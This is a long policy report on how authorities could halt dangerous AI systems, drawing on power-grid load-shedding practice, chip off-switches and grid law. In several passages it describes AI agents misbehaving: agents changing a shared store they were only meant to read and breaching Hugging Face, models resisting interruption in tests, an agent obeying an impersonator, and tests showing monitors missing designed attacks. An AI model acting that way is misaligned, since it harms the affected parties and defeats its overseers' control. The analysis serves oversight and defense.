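| Only cut off the suspicious accounts | $99 million |
| Check for an hour, then stop the model if the alarm is real | $148 million |
| Cut off the suspicious accounts, check for an hour, then stop the model if the alarm is real | $153 million |

Checking is valuable here because it avoids ten or eleven needless shutdowns for every useful one. But if harm grows so quickly that more than about 53% of it would occur during the hour, stopping the model immediately is better than checking first. Anyone with the power to halt a model therefore needs some idea of how fast each kind of emergency develops, as well as how bad it could get.

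An alarm that misfired on only 0.1% of ordinary days would also help, because almost half of its alarms would be real. Operators could instead keep the original alarm, with its 1% misfire rate, and act only when a second one like it also goes off. About 90% of these double alarms would be real, although the pair would miss about 10% of emergencies instead of 5%. This works only if the two alarms make unrelated mistakes. Two monitors that rely on the same developer's records could easily be wrong at the same time.

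The biggest disagreement is over H, and the arithmetic can't settle it. Someone who believes an uncontrolled AI could kill billions of people will want to halt it even if the chance is one in a million. But people who regard such scenarios as science fiction, the view taken in the Washington Examiner article, will give them almost no weight. An official with a few minutes to act can't resolve that dispute, so lawmakers would have to do it beforehand by deciding what level of evidence justifies each kind of order.

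The harm from false alarms also accumulates. After several unnecessary shutdowns, officials may hesitate over the next alarm, and customers may move to open-weight models running on their own hardware, where a halt order would be hard to enforce.

### What would stop working?

Two accidental outages in 2025 give some idea of what a halt would disrupt. On June 10, ChatGPT failed for many users for much of the day after a routine update cut some of OpenAI's servers off from the network. On November 18, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many companies, interrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours. A business with a backup account at another developer could keep working in June, but not necessarily in November. A halt order against one developer would be more like the June outage, while an order against all of them would be more like November's and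 might last much longer.

The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 lasted 18 days, but it is also an imperfect comparison because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Security teams using Mythos to look for flaws in important software were probably the most exposed. An earlier version of the program for this work had about 50 partner organizations, according to Perez. The harm from interrupting such work is hard to measure, since a flaw that defenders miss in June may let an attacker in months later. A halt during an attack is a more urgent problem because the victim may be relying on AI to analyze the attack, as Hugging Face did.

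The harm to hospitals and public services depends on what they use AI for. If a model only drafts a doctor's notes, the doctor can type them for a day. If a hospital uses a model to sort incoming patients by urgency and no longer has enough staff to do it, losing the model could delay treatment for the sickest people. The number of hospitals that use AI is therefore a poor guide to how many could manage without it.

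Perez looked at US emergency-planning rules for health data, grid cybersecurity and banking, and found that none requires an organization to be able to provide its service without AI. Perez wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. Each sector's regulators would set that minimum, such as being able to assess patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing.

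Stopping suddenly can do damage too. In some chemical plants, an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was supposed to prevent, so operators shut equipment down in a set order. An AI agent moving patient records to a new database could leave them split between two systems if it stopped halfway.

California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed these harms in a single clause, which would have required a developer planning a full shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. According to Perez, only one other proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, considers the harm a halt could do. SB 1047's clause was sensible, but it did not specify how much disruption was too much. Because the decision was the developer's, a company that wanted to keep its product online could have cited the clause to justify doing so.

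### Smaller measures and protected uses

The simplest way to reduce the harm from a halt is to limit what it stops. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that stopping a criminal from misusing a commercial model may require only blocking particular accounts or internet addresses, while responding to an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch should be a collection of measures, including ways to safely limit what a system can do without stopping it completely. Kahana thinks this will work only if companies decide in advance how they will respond.

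Perez suggests preparing before anything goes wrong by putting a delay between an agent's instruction and any irreversible result. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before completing it, or a company could keep deleted files recoverable. The delay gives people time to check an alarm, which was worth more than an immediate halt in the earlier example. Because delays also slow routine work, Perez would limit them to actions that could do serious harm and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

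A broad halt could also exempt certain users, as load-shedding plans try to spare hospitals. This would be difficult when a hospital uses a model through a software company, because the developer sees only the software company's account. The developer would then have to exempt all of that company's customers, or the company would have to separate hospital traffic from the rest beforehand.

Exemptions also work differently in the two systems. A utility that exempts one circuit can usually cut another and still shed the required megawatts. If an AI model has a dangerous flaw, the exempt copies have it too, and stopping more of the other copies does not make up for that. Exempting 10% of users might leave 10% of the danger, or almost all of it if one compromised agent is enough to cause the whole disaster.

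Many organizations would still want to be on the list, because a protected organization keeps its service and avoids the expense of a backup, while any added danger falls mostly on others. On the grid, protecting one circuit means longer outages for other customers, who then have a reason to object, but the people bearing the extra risk from AI may never know about it. Essential services can also be left off the list. In Texas in 2021, many gas sites were missing from the protected lists partly because their owners had to apply. A regulator would therefore need to reject weak claims and also look for essential services that had not applied.

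A partial solution is to protect particular functions instead of whole organizations. A hospital's system for assessing patients might qualify, but its billing system would not. The hospital might also have to show in a yearly drill that it can't yet do the job without AI, and explain how it plans to change that. These rules would keep the list shorter and give organizations a reason to build backups. They would also limit the risk that an attacker who stole a protected hospital's login could keep an agent running after everyone else's had stopped.

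## Who would have to switch off what, and how would service resume?

A halt order has to reach someone who can carry it out, and several companies usually share control of an AI agent. The model only chooses the agent's steps. A separate program executes them, using passwords and digital keys that open email accounts, databases and other services. Perez points out that this program is conventional software. People can stop it by revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

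### Six places to stop an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt a running agent:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's developer | The agent gets no new instructions | Steps the program has already begun |
| The program's connections to tools | The deployer | The agent loses a tool, such as email | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
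| The program's server | The deployer or a cloud company | That copy of the program stops | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The model's developer | The model stops answering requests | The program, with its earlier requests to tools still pending |
| The processors | In principle, a chip maker or regulator | Computing stops on those chips | Work on other chips |
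| The power supply | A utility or the data center | The equipment there shuts down | Anything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

The list isn't complete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that store would have been another way to disrupt them.

Feldgoise and colleagues divide the possible interventions into "levels" and call whoever has technical control at each level the "intervention owner". The owner may be a company with no other connection to the agent. At each level, the owner can act narrowly or broadly. On the network, for example, it might block one internet address or disconnect many, and in a data center it might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

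Some companies already sell tools for the narrow kind of stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the agent's credentials. Such a tool helps the company that installed it but gives an outside official no way to stop the agent. Perez found no law in force that covers the program's server, the processors or the power supply.

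### A halt order, minute by minute

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. A made-up case shows how much there is to work out.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that buys stock for shops. The agent company runs the agent's program on machines rented from a cloud company. The program uses a model to make its decisions, and a separate model company runs that model in its own data center. One afternoon the agent, told to find lower prices, starts using stolen logins to get into suppliers' computers. A supplier notices and calls a duty officer with the power to issue halt orders to all three companies. No such officer exists today, and the times in this example are invented.

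| Minute | Who is on the line | What the officer asks or orders | How the officer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier | Give the intruder's internet address, the times and the logins it used | Calls back on the supplier's listed number |
| 5 | The cloud company | Name the customer at that address; cut its machines' outside connections but leave them running; copy their memory and disks | The supplier sees no new connections |
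| 12 | The agent company | Revoke the agent's keys; cancel scheduled tasks; list everywhere else the program runs; name the model company | An old key no longer works |
| 18 | The model company | Refuse requests from the agent company's account; save its past requests; search other accounts for the same behavior | A test request gets a refusal |
| 25 | Services the agent used | Hold unfinished payments and orders; close any accounts the agent opened | Each service lists what it has held |
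| 40 | All three companies | Compare records, then narrow, widen or end the order | The records agree on the agent's last action |

The officer calls the cloud company first because the internet address is the only lead. Disconnecting the machines from the network stops the intrusion as quickly as switching them off would, and it preserves their memory, which may show what the agent was about to do.

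Ordinary backup software could restart the agent after the cut at minute 5. Many companies set up their programs so that when one copy stops responding, another starts somewhere else. A new copy might therefore start automatically on a different company's machines at minute 6 and keep working until the agent company revoked its keys at minute 12. The gap would be shorter if a second officer called the agent company as soon as the cloud company identified it.

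If the model company's search of its other accounts turns up agents at 40 other customers doing the same thing, the fault is probably in the model. The officer would then have to decide, about 20 minutes into the emergency, whether to stop the model for every customer.

Investigators will need the copied memory and disks, the requests to the model and its answers, the records of every login, and the officer's log of who ordered what and when. Companies should keep these records out of the agent's reach so it can't alter them. Chinese rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect in July 2026, already require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.

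European law would not produce a sequence like this one. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act specifies who must notify whom, but Perez notes that it requires nobody to confirm that a system has stopped running. The duty to act can also fall on the wrong company, because a business that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system becomes the legal "provider", even if the original developer still operates the underlying model.

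### Why a power cut is easier to order

In a general shortage, a coordinator can order companies to cut a set number of megawatts and let them choose which circuits to switch off, because a 100 MW cut in one town has much the same effect as a 100 MW cut in another. Nearly every AI halt would be more like the New Orleans order of 2025, which could work only if the cuts were in the right place.

The companies behind an agent can still partly back one another up. Suppose each of the three has a 90% chance of acting within ten minutes of a call, and their failures are unrelated. If there is one copy of the program and no substitute model, any one of them can stop the agent from taking new steps, and the chance that at least one acts in time is 99.9%. But shutting down the program, revoking its keys and closing its access to the model takes all three companies, and the chance that they all act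 in time is about 73%. An officer can therefore expect to interrupt an agent fairly reliably, but is much less certain to stop it completely.

### What happened when cooperation was voluntary

The internet industry has already tried to stop a program running on many organizations' machines. Conficker, which first appeared in November 2008, was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread to millions of Windows computers whose owners had not installed a recent security update. Every day each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. Whoever wrote Conficker could take command of the machines by registering just one of those names.

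Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names, so they could register or block the names first. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how this effort began with one firm registering names at its own expense and grew into a volunteer group that included Microsoft, antivirus companies and the organizations that run domains such as .com. Piscitello worked for ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system.

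In February 2009 a new version appeared that would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, across more than 100 national and other domains. The group had less than three weeks to organize a response across more than 100 countries. Some national registries refused to block names without a court order, and even a day's delay mattered because the list changed daily. Some of the group's contact details were out of date or led to people who had no authority to act.

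Nobody is known to have used the network for a major attack, and most group members interviewed for The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, considered the effort a success. But in March 2009 volunteers failed to register three domains, which allowed nearly a million infected computers to update to a new version of the worm. The group had no way to assign work or hold anyone responsible for it. One member told the reviewers that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because people would quit. At least five million computers were still infected when the review was written, and the worm's author was never identified.

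Conficker was a fairly easy test of voluntary cooperation, because the defenders had weeks to prepare and almost no commercial reason to refuse. Blocking an unused domain name costs little, whereas a company that halts an AI model loses revenue and lets down its customers. Legal authority would have fixed only some of the group's problems. It could have compelled a reluctant registry in the same country but not one abroad, and it would not have corrected a wrong phone number. Piscitello also warns against simply replacing volunteers with formal structures, because some people can only take part informally.

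For AI, Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. Even a fast court would struggle to meet the timetable above.

### Fake orders and practice runs

Attackers could also abuse a system for halting AI quickly. Someone who forged a halt order might shut down a hospital's software, or switch off a victim's AI defenses just before an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could misuse an off switch to shut down other AI activities.

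Perez describes a stranger who changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over administrative control. The recipient of an order therefore has to check that the sender is who they claim to be and has authority for that particular action. The agent should have no say in either question. Some models have acted to prevent their own interruption in tests, so the agent must also be unable to change the controls.

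Grid operators talk over fixed channels and know one another's voices. An AI authority could start with a registered phone number for each company, a digital signature on every written order and a callback for spoken ones. Each check takes time, so smaller orders should need fewer. One officer might be enough to cut off a single account for an hour, while stopping a model for everyone might require two.

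Drills would show whether any of this works. The simplest would be to call every emergency number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and check whether someone with the authority to act answers. A better drill would be to plant a harmless test agent across several companies' systems and time how long they take to find it, isolate it and prove that it has stopped. NERC's rules require reliability coordinators to hold two drills a year just on restoring the grid after a blackout.

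When a monitor flags that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default for other companies to copy, because the activity stops if staff can't decide. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after the event.

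### Copies beyond the order's reach

The order in the example depended on three companies answering the phone and obeying. Stopping a model outside their control would be much harder.

| Where the model runs | Who could stop it | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| On a foreign developer's servers | The developer or its government | Persuading them |
| As an open-weight copy on rented machines | The cloud company | Finding it among other customers' work |
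| As an open-weight copy on privately owned machines | The owner | Finding the machines and getting legal access |
| On thousands of hacked computers | Thousands of owners, most of them unaware | The same one that kept Conficker alive |

A website that hosts an open-weight model can take it down, which stops new downloads, but people can still run the copies they already have. Perez found no law aimed at such websites. The most capable models need specialized chips with far more memory than most home computers have, which limits what private owners can run, though this limit matters less as smaller models improve.

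Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider what an emergency shutdown would take. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that focuses on extreme risks from AI. They think shutting down a rogue system would be relatively straightforward if it were confined to a few known data centers, but they aren't sure anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers.

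Most of the paper deals with a longer halt to AI development, and it rates how ready the technology is for 35 measures that might help. Fifteen, including data center inspections, face no technical obstacle. Twelve need significant work. The other eight, including restrictions on consumer computers, have no working prototype or have important parts that nobody has defined. The paper calls these ratings preliminary. They cover only the technology, so continuous government monitoring of data centers gets the top rating even though few countries would readily agree to it. The paper acknowledges that its measures would greatly expand government authority, but argues that regulating dangerous AI after its release would be even more invasive, and perhaps impossible.

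Finding large data centers is the easier part. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that satellites can spot them, even in other countries. But a satellite can't show which model is running inside, and a foreign government still has to agree to stop it.

This is a serious problem for any country acting alone. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The quotation in the title refers to superintelligence built in the United States, which a British switch could not turn off. A national switch could still stop an agent running in a British data center, so the objection is a better argument against relying on the switch than against having one.

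### Chips that need permission to run

Another approach is to build the off switch into the chips, so that it works wherever they are. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for such a chip:

1. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, sit throughout the chip. Each controls something the chip can't do without, such as part of its arithmetic.
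2. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues the licenses.
3. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The issuer halts these chips by not renewing their licenses. This requires no "off" signal, which might never reach a machine in a hidden building with no internet connection. Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip. To unlock a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

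The design is much better suited to stolen chips than to an emergency. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken connection to the issuer doesn't shut down legitimate users. But a dangerous system can then also keep running for days after the issuer stops renewing its licenses. If a busy chip's license lasts 48 hours and chips renew at different times, the average chip would run for another 24 hours after the decision. A ten-minute license would stop it much sooner, but then any ten-minute network failure could shut down every chip that depended on the issuer.

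The issuer's signing key is another weak point. A thief who stole it could approve unlimited use, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie's proposed safeguards include secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. These would reduce both risks, although each additional signer could also delay a renewal.

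Existing chips would not have the blocks, so the switch would cover only new ones. Axios reports that the think tank's version would work only if countries with access to advanced chips coordinated to make sure all of those chips included it. Petrie deliberately leaves open who would decide on licenses, which is the main issue for many critics. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposes operating licenses as part of a wider push to expand government control over computing. It notes that a company could lose its license for refusing to report how it used its chips. An official with that power could use it to enforce many policies unrelated to emergencies.

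### How grids handle borders

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed that countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and China build a shared switch that could rapidly deactivate AI systems worldwide. No such switch exists. Power grids also cross borders, and their operators handle emergencies without a world authority.

In North America, a coordinator can give orders across the US-Canada border. MISO, based in Indiana, is the reliability coordinator for the Canadian province of Manitoba. It can instruct the utility there because the province has adopted the reliability standards and the utility has an agreement with MISO. Ontario has its own coordinator, so emergencies near its border may involve two coordinators.

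Under NERC standard IRO-014, if one coordinator believes there is an emergency and another doesn't, both must operate as though there is one, even if they argue about who was right afterward. The coordinator that doubts the emergency must also carry out the other's plan, with narrow exceptions similar to those for other operating instructions.

Europe gives central bodies less power. Each national transmission operator decides whether to shed load in its own country. Regional centers help operators plan, and operators must normally follow some of their instructions about using cross-border lines, but the centers don't run the grid in real time. Operators must also help their neighbors in an emergency when asked. For the fastest emergencies, they rely on relay settings agreed in advance. In November 2006, the European grid split into three parts after a German operator switched off a major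 line. Relays in several countries cut off more than 15 million households within seconds, without an international order, and operators rejoined the three parts in under 40 minutes.

The European arrangement would be easier to adapt to AI, because no government would have to take orders from another. Countries could agree on a few triggers, keep contacts on duty around the clock and promise to stop dangerous systems on their own territory when a partner presented evidence. IRO-014's rule would be much harder to adapt. Neighboring grid operators have a strong reason to take each other's warnings seriously, because a failure in Ontario can black out New York within minutes. But a government asked to halt its leading AI company might suspect the warning was meant to help a foreign rival.

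### Turning it back on

Grid operators restore power in stages. After load shedding, the coordinator tells companies how much they may reconnect, watches the frequency and reserves, and then releases more. When power returns to homes that have been cold for hours, all the heaters start at once and draw extra power, so reconnecting everyone together could cause another shortage. After a complete blackout, a few plants that can start without outside electricity provide power to others, and operators build up small working areas before joining them. The coordinator's restoration plan must set out the conditions for reconnecting areas and for handing control back.

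No law or policy in Perez's survey specifies who may authorize the restart of an AI system, and Anthropic's models came back in negotiated stages. Perez proposes that every emergency order state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them.

For the shop-buying agent, a restart might go like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further |
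|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run in isolation, with imitation suppliers | A known cause, a repair and many test runs without an intrusion |
| 2 | Suggest purchases that a person must approve | No suspicious suggestions over several days |
| 3 | Buy small amounts for 1% of customers | Suppliers' own records show nothing unusual |
| 4 | Return to normal, with extra monitoring | None, but the officer can order another halt |

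The isolated tests need to be extensive. If an agent completes *n* independent test runs without misbehaving, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, but if the agent then goes back to doing 100,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 intrusions a day. Ruling out more than one failure in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 clean runs, and even those only help if the tests resemble real work.

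A lack of alerts from a monitor is weak evidence too. Anthropic tried 40 specially designed attacks on one of its monitoring systems, ten times each. The system missed half of them every time and reliably caught only eight, according to Axios. The third stage therefore relies on suppliers' records, which neither the agent nor its maker controls.

The agent company understands its own repair best, but it loses money every day the agent is off, so it has a reason to restart too early. The officer who ordered the halt has a reason to wait too long, because people will blame that officer if the agent misbehaves again and will hardly notice a needless week of delay. An independent evaluator could test the repair and publish a finding, and the officer would then decide by a deadline whether to restart the agent. Outside testers find problems that companies miss. For example, METR, a nonprofit that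 evaluates AI, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and discovered several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

The people restarting an agent also have to clear out what it left behind. Many agents keep notes about their tasks, and an agent that restarts with these may resume the intrusion. Its list of pending tasks may also be out of date and include orders for stock that the shops have since bought elsewhere. If the halt covered a whole model, thousands of customers' programs would try to reconnect at once, just as heaters in a cold town all draw power when electricity returns. The model company would need to let them back in groups, after checking that its own monitoring and record-keeping were working.

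## Could grid operators halt AI by cutting its power?

Data centers are electricity customers, so a utility can disconnect one, and in a shortage a reliability coordinator can order the utility to do so. In 2025 Texas passed a law that makes large new data centers easier to cut off. In 2026 the US Energy Secretary repeatedly let grid operators order data centers to switch to their backup generators. These powers exist to protect other customers' electricity, and most would leave the AI running.

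### Texas's Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* gives ERCOT three ways to reduce what large customers take from the grid.

The strictest rule applies during firm load shed. Before a utility connects a customer to its high-voltage lines, it must have a procedure for cutting that customer off and install any equipment the procedure needs. The rule covers customers connected after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial sites and gas facilities. Data centers connected by that date can still lose power in ordinary load shedding, but the law requires no special equipment for them.

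ERCOT can also act before ordinary customers lose power. New or expanded sites above 75 MW, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission can lower, must tell their utility about any backup generators that can supply at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used up the services it buys on the market, except those that steady the frequency, it can have utilities order these sites to run their generators or use less power.

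Finally, ERCOT must set up a voluntary program that pays sites of 75 MW or more to cut their demand when it expects an emergency. The sites get at least 24 hours' notice.

The law leaves many details to the commission, which was still working on them in fall 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The equipment requirement doesn't depend on a site's size, and its start date has passed.

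PJM, the reliability coordinator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., planned to cut power to new data centers of 50 MW or more first in a shortage, unless they brought their own generation (Tom's Hardware, *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*). FERC rejected the plan in October 2026 and left the issue largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

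### Federal orders on backup generators

The federal orders rely on section 202(c), the Energy Secretary's general emergency power. The first let ERCOT order backup generators at data centers and other large customers to run between January 24 and 27, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): ERCOT 202-26-01* (2026). PJM received similar orders in January, May, June and September, and Combs reports another order in October.

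During an unusual heat wave in May, PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak and asked for help. The Secretary issued the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) the following day. It let PJM order backup generators to run as a last resort before cutting firm load, or while doing so. Generators at hospitals, 911 call centers, water plants and similar sites were exempt. PJM had to report any use within a day, and the order expired after three days.

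PJM came close to using this authority on the evening of July 2, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that Florida did use backup generation during a cold spell in February.

The Secretary declares the emergency in advance, and control room operators decide whether and when to act. An AI halt power could work the same way. When the risk seemed high, an official could authorize halts for the next few days, and a duty officer could then order one within minutes.

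But a data center on backup power is still computing, so these orders change where it gets electricity without stopping the AI:

| Power | When it applies | What the data center does | Does the AI stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas: cut during firm load shed | ERCOT is already cutting ordinary customers | Loses its grid supply | Only if it has too little backup |
| Texas: generators or lower demand | Just before that point | Runs its generators or uses less power | Only if it chooses to use less |
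| Texas: paid program | ERCOT expects an emergency | Reduces demand with a day's notice | Partly, and the company picks the work to pause |
| Federal orders of 2026 | Just before or during cuts to firm load | Runs its generators | No |

### The legal obstacle

None of these powers lets anyone cut off a data center because of what its computers are doing. ERCOT can use Senate Bill 6 only in connection with a power emergency, and a reliability coordinator's orders must protect the reliability of its area. Section 202(c) also covers emergencies with "other causes" than a power shortage, but it provides for orders to supply electricity rather than to cut off a customer.

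An official might still try to stretch grid law to cut an AI system's power, as the Commerce Department stretched export law in June 2026. The legal case would be strongest if the system attacked the grid, because the President could then declare a grid security emergency. If it attacked banks, for example, no grid law would clearly apply.

Stretching grid law to cover AI could also harm the grid. Load shedding works because companies obey their coordinator without debating the reason. If coordinators also passed on orders about AI, companies might question whether an instruction was about reliability, and delay acting even when it was.

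### Why the computers might keep running

Even a lawful power cut might not stop the AI. When a data center loses its grid supply, batteries take over at once, followed by generators. A site with two days of fuel can run that long, or longer if trucks can deliver more.

Some sites won't need the grid at all, so a utility couldn't cut off their power. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, describes companies building their own power supply because grid connections take so long. Marshall (2026) reports in *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* that the largest technology companies have also pledged to provide their own power for AI.

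A developer can also move the work to other data centers. Suppose it serves a model from five equal data centers, each running at 75% of capacity. If a utility cuts off one, the other four can take over its work by running at about 94%. Stopping the model would take cuts at several sites, perhaps in different regions with different coordinators. A training run is harder to move, but a developer with enough spare chips can resume it elsewhere from a saved copy.

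Many data centers also house other companies' computers. The utility's switch usually controls the whole building, so a cut aimed at one AI developer might take down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The federal orders exempt generators at hospitals, but it's unclear how they apply to a commercial data center that runs a hospital's software.

A successful power cut erases the computers' working memory, including any records not yet saved to disk. Disconnecting the computers from the internet instead would avoid this loss.

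### What happens when a data center drops off the grid

Suddenly cutting off a large data center can endanger the grid by leaving it with too much power, the opposite of what happens when a generator fails. Power plants keep producing as much as they did a moment earlier, and the surplus energy speeds up their rotors, so the frequency rises. The voltage also rises, because power lines absorb less reactive power when they carry less current.

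The best-documented case happened in Virginia in July 2024, when a lightning arrester, which protects lines from voltage surges, failed and disturbed a 230-kilovolt line. Grids normally withstand such faults, but protective controls at dozens of data centers responded by switching to backup power, and about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid. No other customers lost power, but frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring them back to normal, according to Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*.

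A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, also in northern Virginia. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts the loss at 3,800 MW, the most in PJM's history, though other accounts range from 3,000 to 4,000 MW. A routine fault on one line again triggered the loss, according to *PJM to Data Centers* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026). In May the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had told Marshall that better communication had greatly reduced such events in Virginia, but the July event suggests that the problem was still growing.

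The formula for a generator failure also works for a loss of load, with the frequency going up. On a system with 60,000 MW of generating capacity online and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing 3,800 MW of demand gives:

60 × 3,800 / (2 × 4 × 60,000) ≈ 0.48 Hz per second

If nothing responded, frequency would take just over a second to pass 60.5 Hz, where some generators start to disconnect. PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which is many times larger, so its frequency moves much less.

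Operators could avoid most of this danger by disconnecting data centers gradually. If they removed the same 3,800 MW in ten steps a few minutes apart, each step would push the frequency up a tenth as fast, and power plants could reduce their output between steps.

The same problem would arise even if an AI authority never touched the power supply, because idle chips use much less electricity. *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports that a large data center's demand can plunge by 300 MW within moments of a training phase ending. It also cites an estimate that AI could need 50,000 MW at its peak by 2030. If an order to stop all AI models removed even a tenth of that at once, the loss would be bigger than in July 2026. Anyone ordering a broad halt should therefore call the reliability coordinators first and stop the models in stages, then take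 the same care when restarting them.

An attacker could cause these swings deliberately. The Institute for Progress warns that someone who took over a data center's load-management software could start and stop huge computing jobs to destabilize the grid. A central system for switching off many data centers would be an even more attractive target.

### NERC's alert and the coming standard

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). An analyst told Marshall it was only the third such alert ever. It went to grid companies, not data centers, and set out seven "essential actions", which include:

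- collecting detailed data on how each large computing site uses power and when it switches to backup
- checking whether the grid can withstand losing several sites at once
- testing new sites before they enter service
- fixing the grid's side of the connection so that routine faults don't knock sites offline
- setting up direct communication with data centers and sending them instructions to prevent emergencies

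Companies had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC can't penalize them for not taking the recommended actions. It also recommends, but does not require, that data centers comply with the instructions.

NERC plans to make some duties binding by registering data centers as a new kind of entity. The draft criteria cover sites that can draw at least 20 MW, connect at 60 kilovolts or more, and have at least 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). NERC has committed to filing the criteria and the first standards by December 31, 2026. FERC must then approve them, and companies will need time to comply. Marshall reported that the standards could take effect in 2027, but the Institute for Progress thinks enforceable duties are unlikely before 2028.

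Registration alone would not require a data center to obey its reliability coordinator. IRO-001 lists the kinds of companies that must comply, and data centers are not among them, so NERC would have to add them or include an equivalent duty in a new standard. Utilities want data centers to meet requirements like those for power plants. The Data Center Coalition objects to rules that single out one industry and wants any standard to reflect what the equipment can do. Nvidia says its newer chip systems already smooth out sharp swings in demand.

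### Are energy rules a useful lever for AI safety?

The case for using energy rules is that a developer can copy a model to another country in hours, but a data center that uses as much power as a city can't move and is hard to hide. It needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and either usually requires somebody's permission. Power switches also work even if an AI system has taken over the software meant to control it.

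This argument is most useful for identifying information that a halt authority could use. In its alert, NERC already tells grid planners to ask whether a site will do AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing, and to review the site again if the use changes. Electricity companies have also charged by the purpose of computing before. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's utility, has a special rate for blockchain computing and can cut those customers' supply for up to 300 hours a year. A halt authority with access to such records would know which buildings mattered, who supplied them and how long their backup power would last. It would need a legal right to see the records, because planners collect them in confidence for engineering studies.

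Regulators could also attach conditions to a grid connection. The Institute for Progress proposes faster connections for data centers that agree to be cut off during power shortages and meet security requirements. The proposal is meant to protect the grid, but regulators could also require a tested way to shut the site down in exchange for the faster connection. If the conditions were too strict, more companies would avoid the conditions by building their own power plants.

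These rules would miss small systems. Suppose a chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts and one copy of a model needs eight chips, or 16 kilowatts. Then 1,250 copies would fit within NERC's 20-megawatt threshold. Energy rules are therefore reasonable for tracking the largest training runs and services, but nearly useless against a stolen model on rented machines. Grid operators also have no expertise in judging whether a model is dangerous, so someone else would have to decide and give them a clear instruction.

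### A power cut as a last resort

A power cut makes most sense when a dangerous system is running in one known building and its developer refuses to stop it or has lost control of the servers. With new legal authority, the sequence might be:

1. Network companies disconnect the building from the internet, so that the system can't act outside it.
2. The halt authority warns the reliability coordinator, which prepares to reduce generation.
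3. People at the site prevent the generators and batteries from taking over.
4. The utility cuts the supply in stages and keeps it off.

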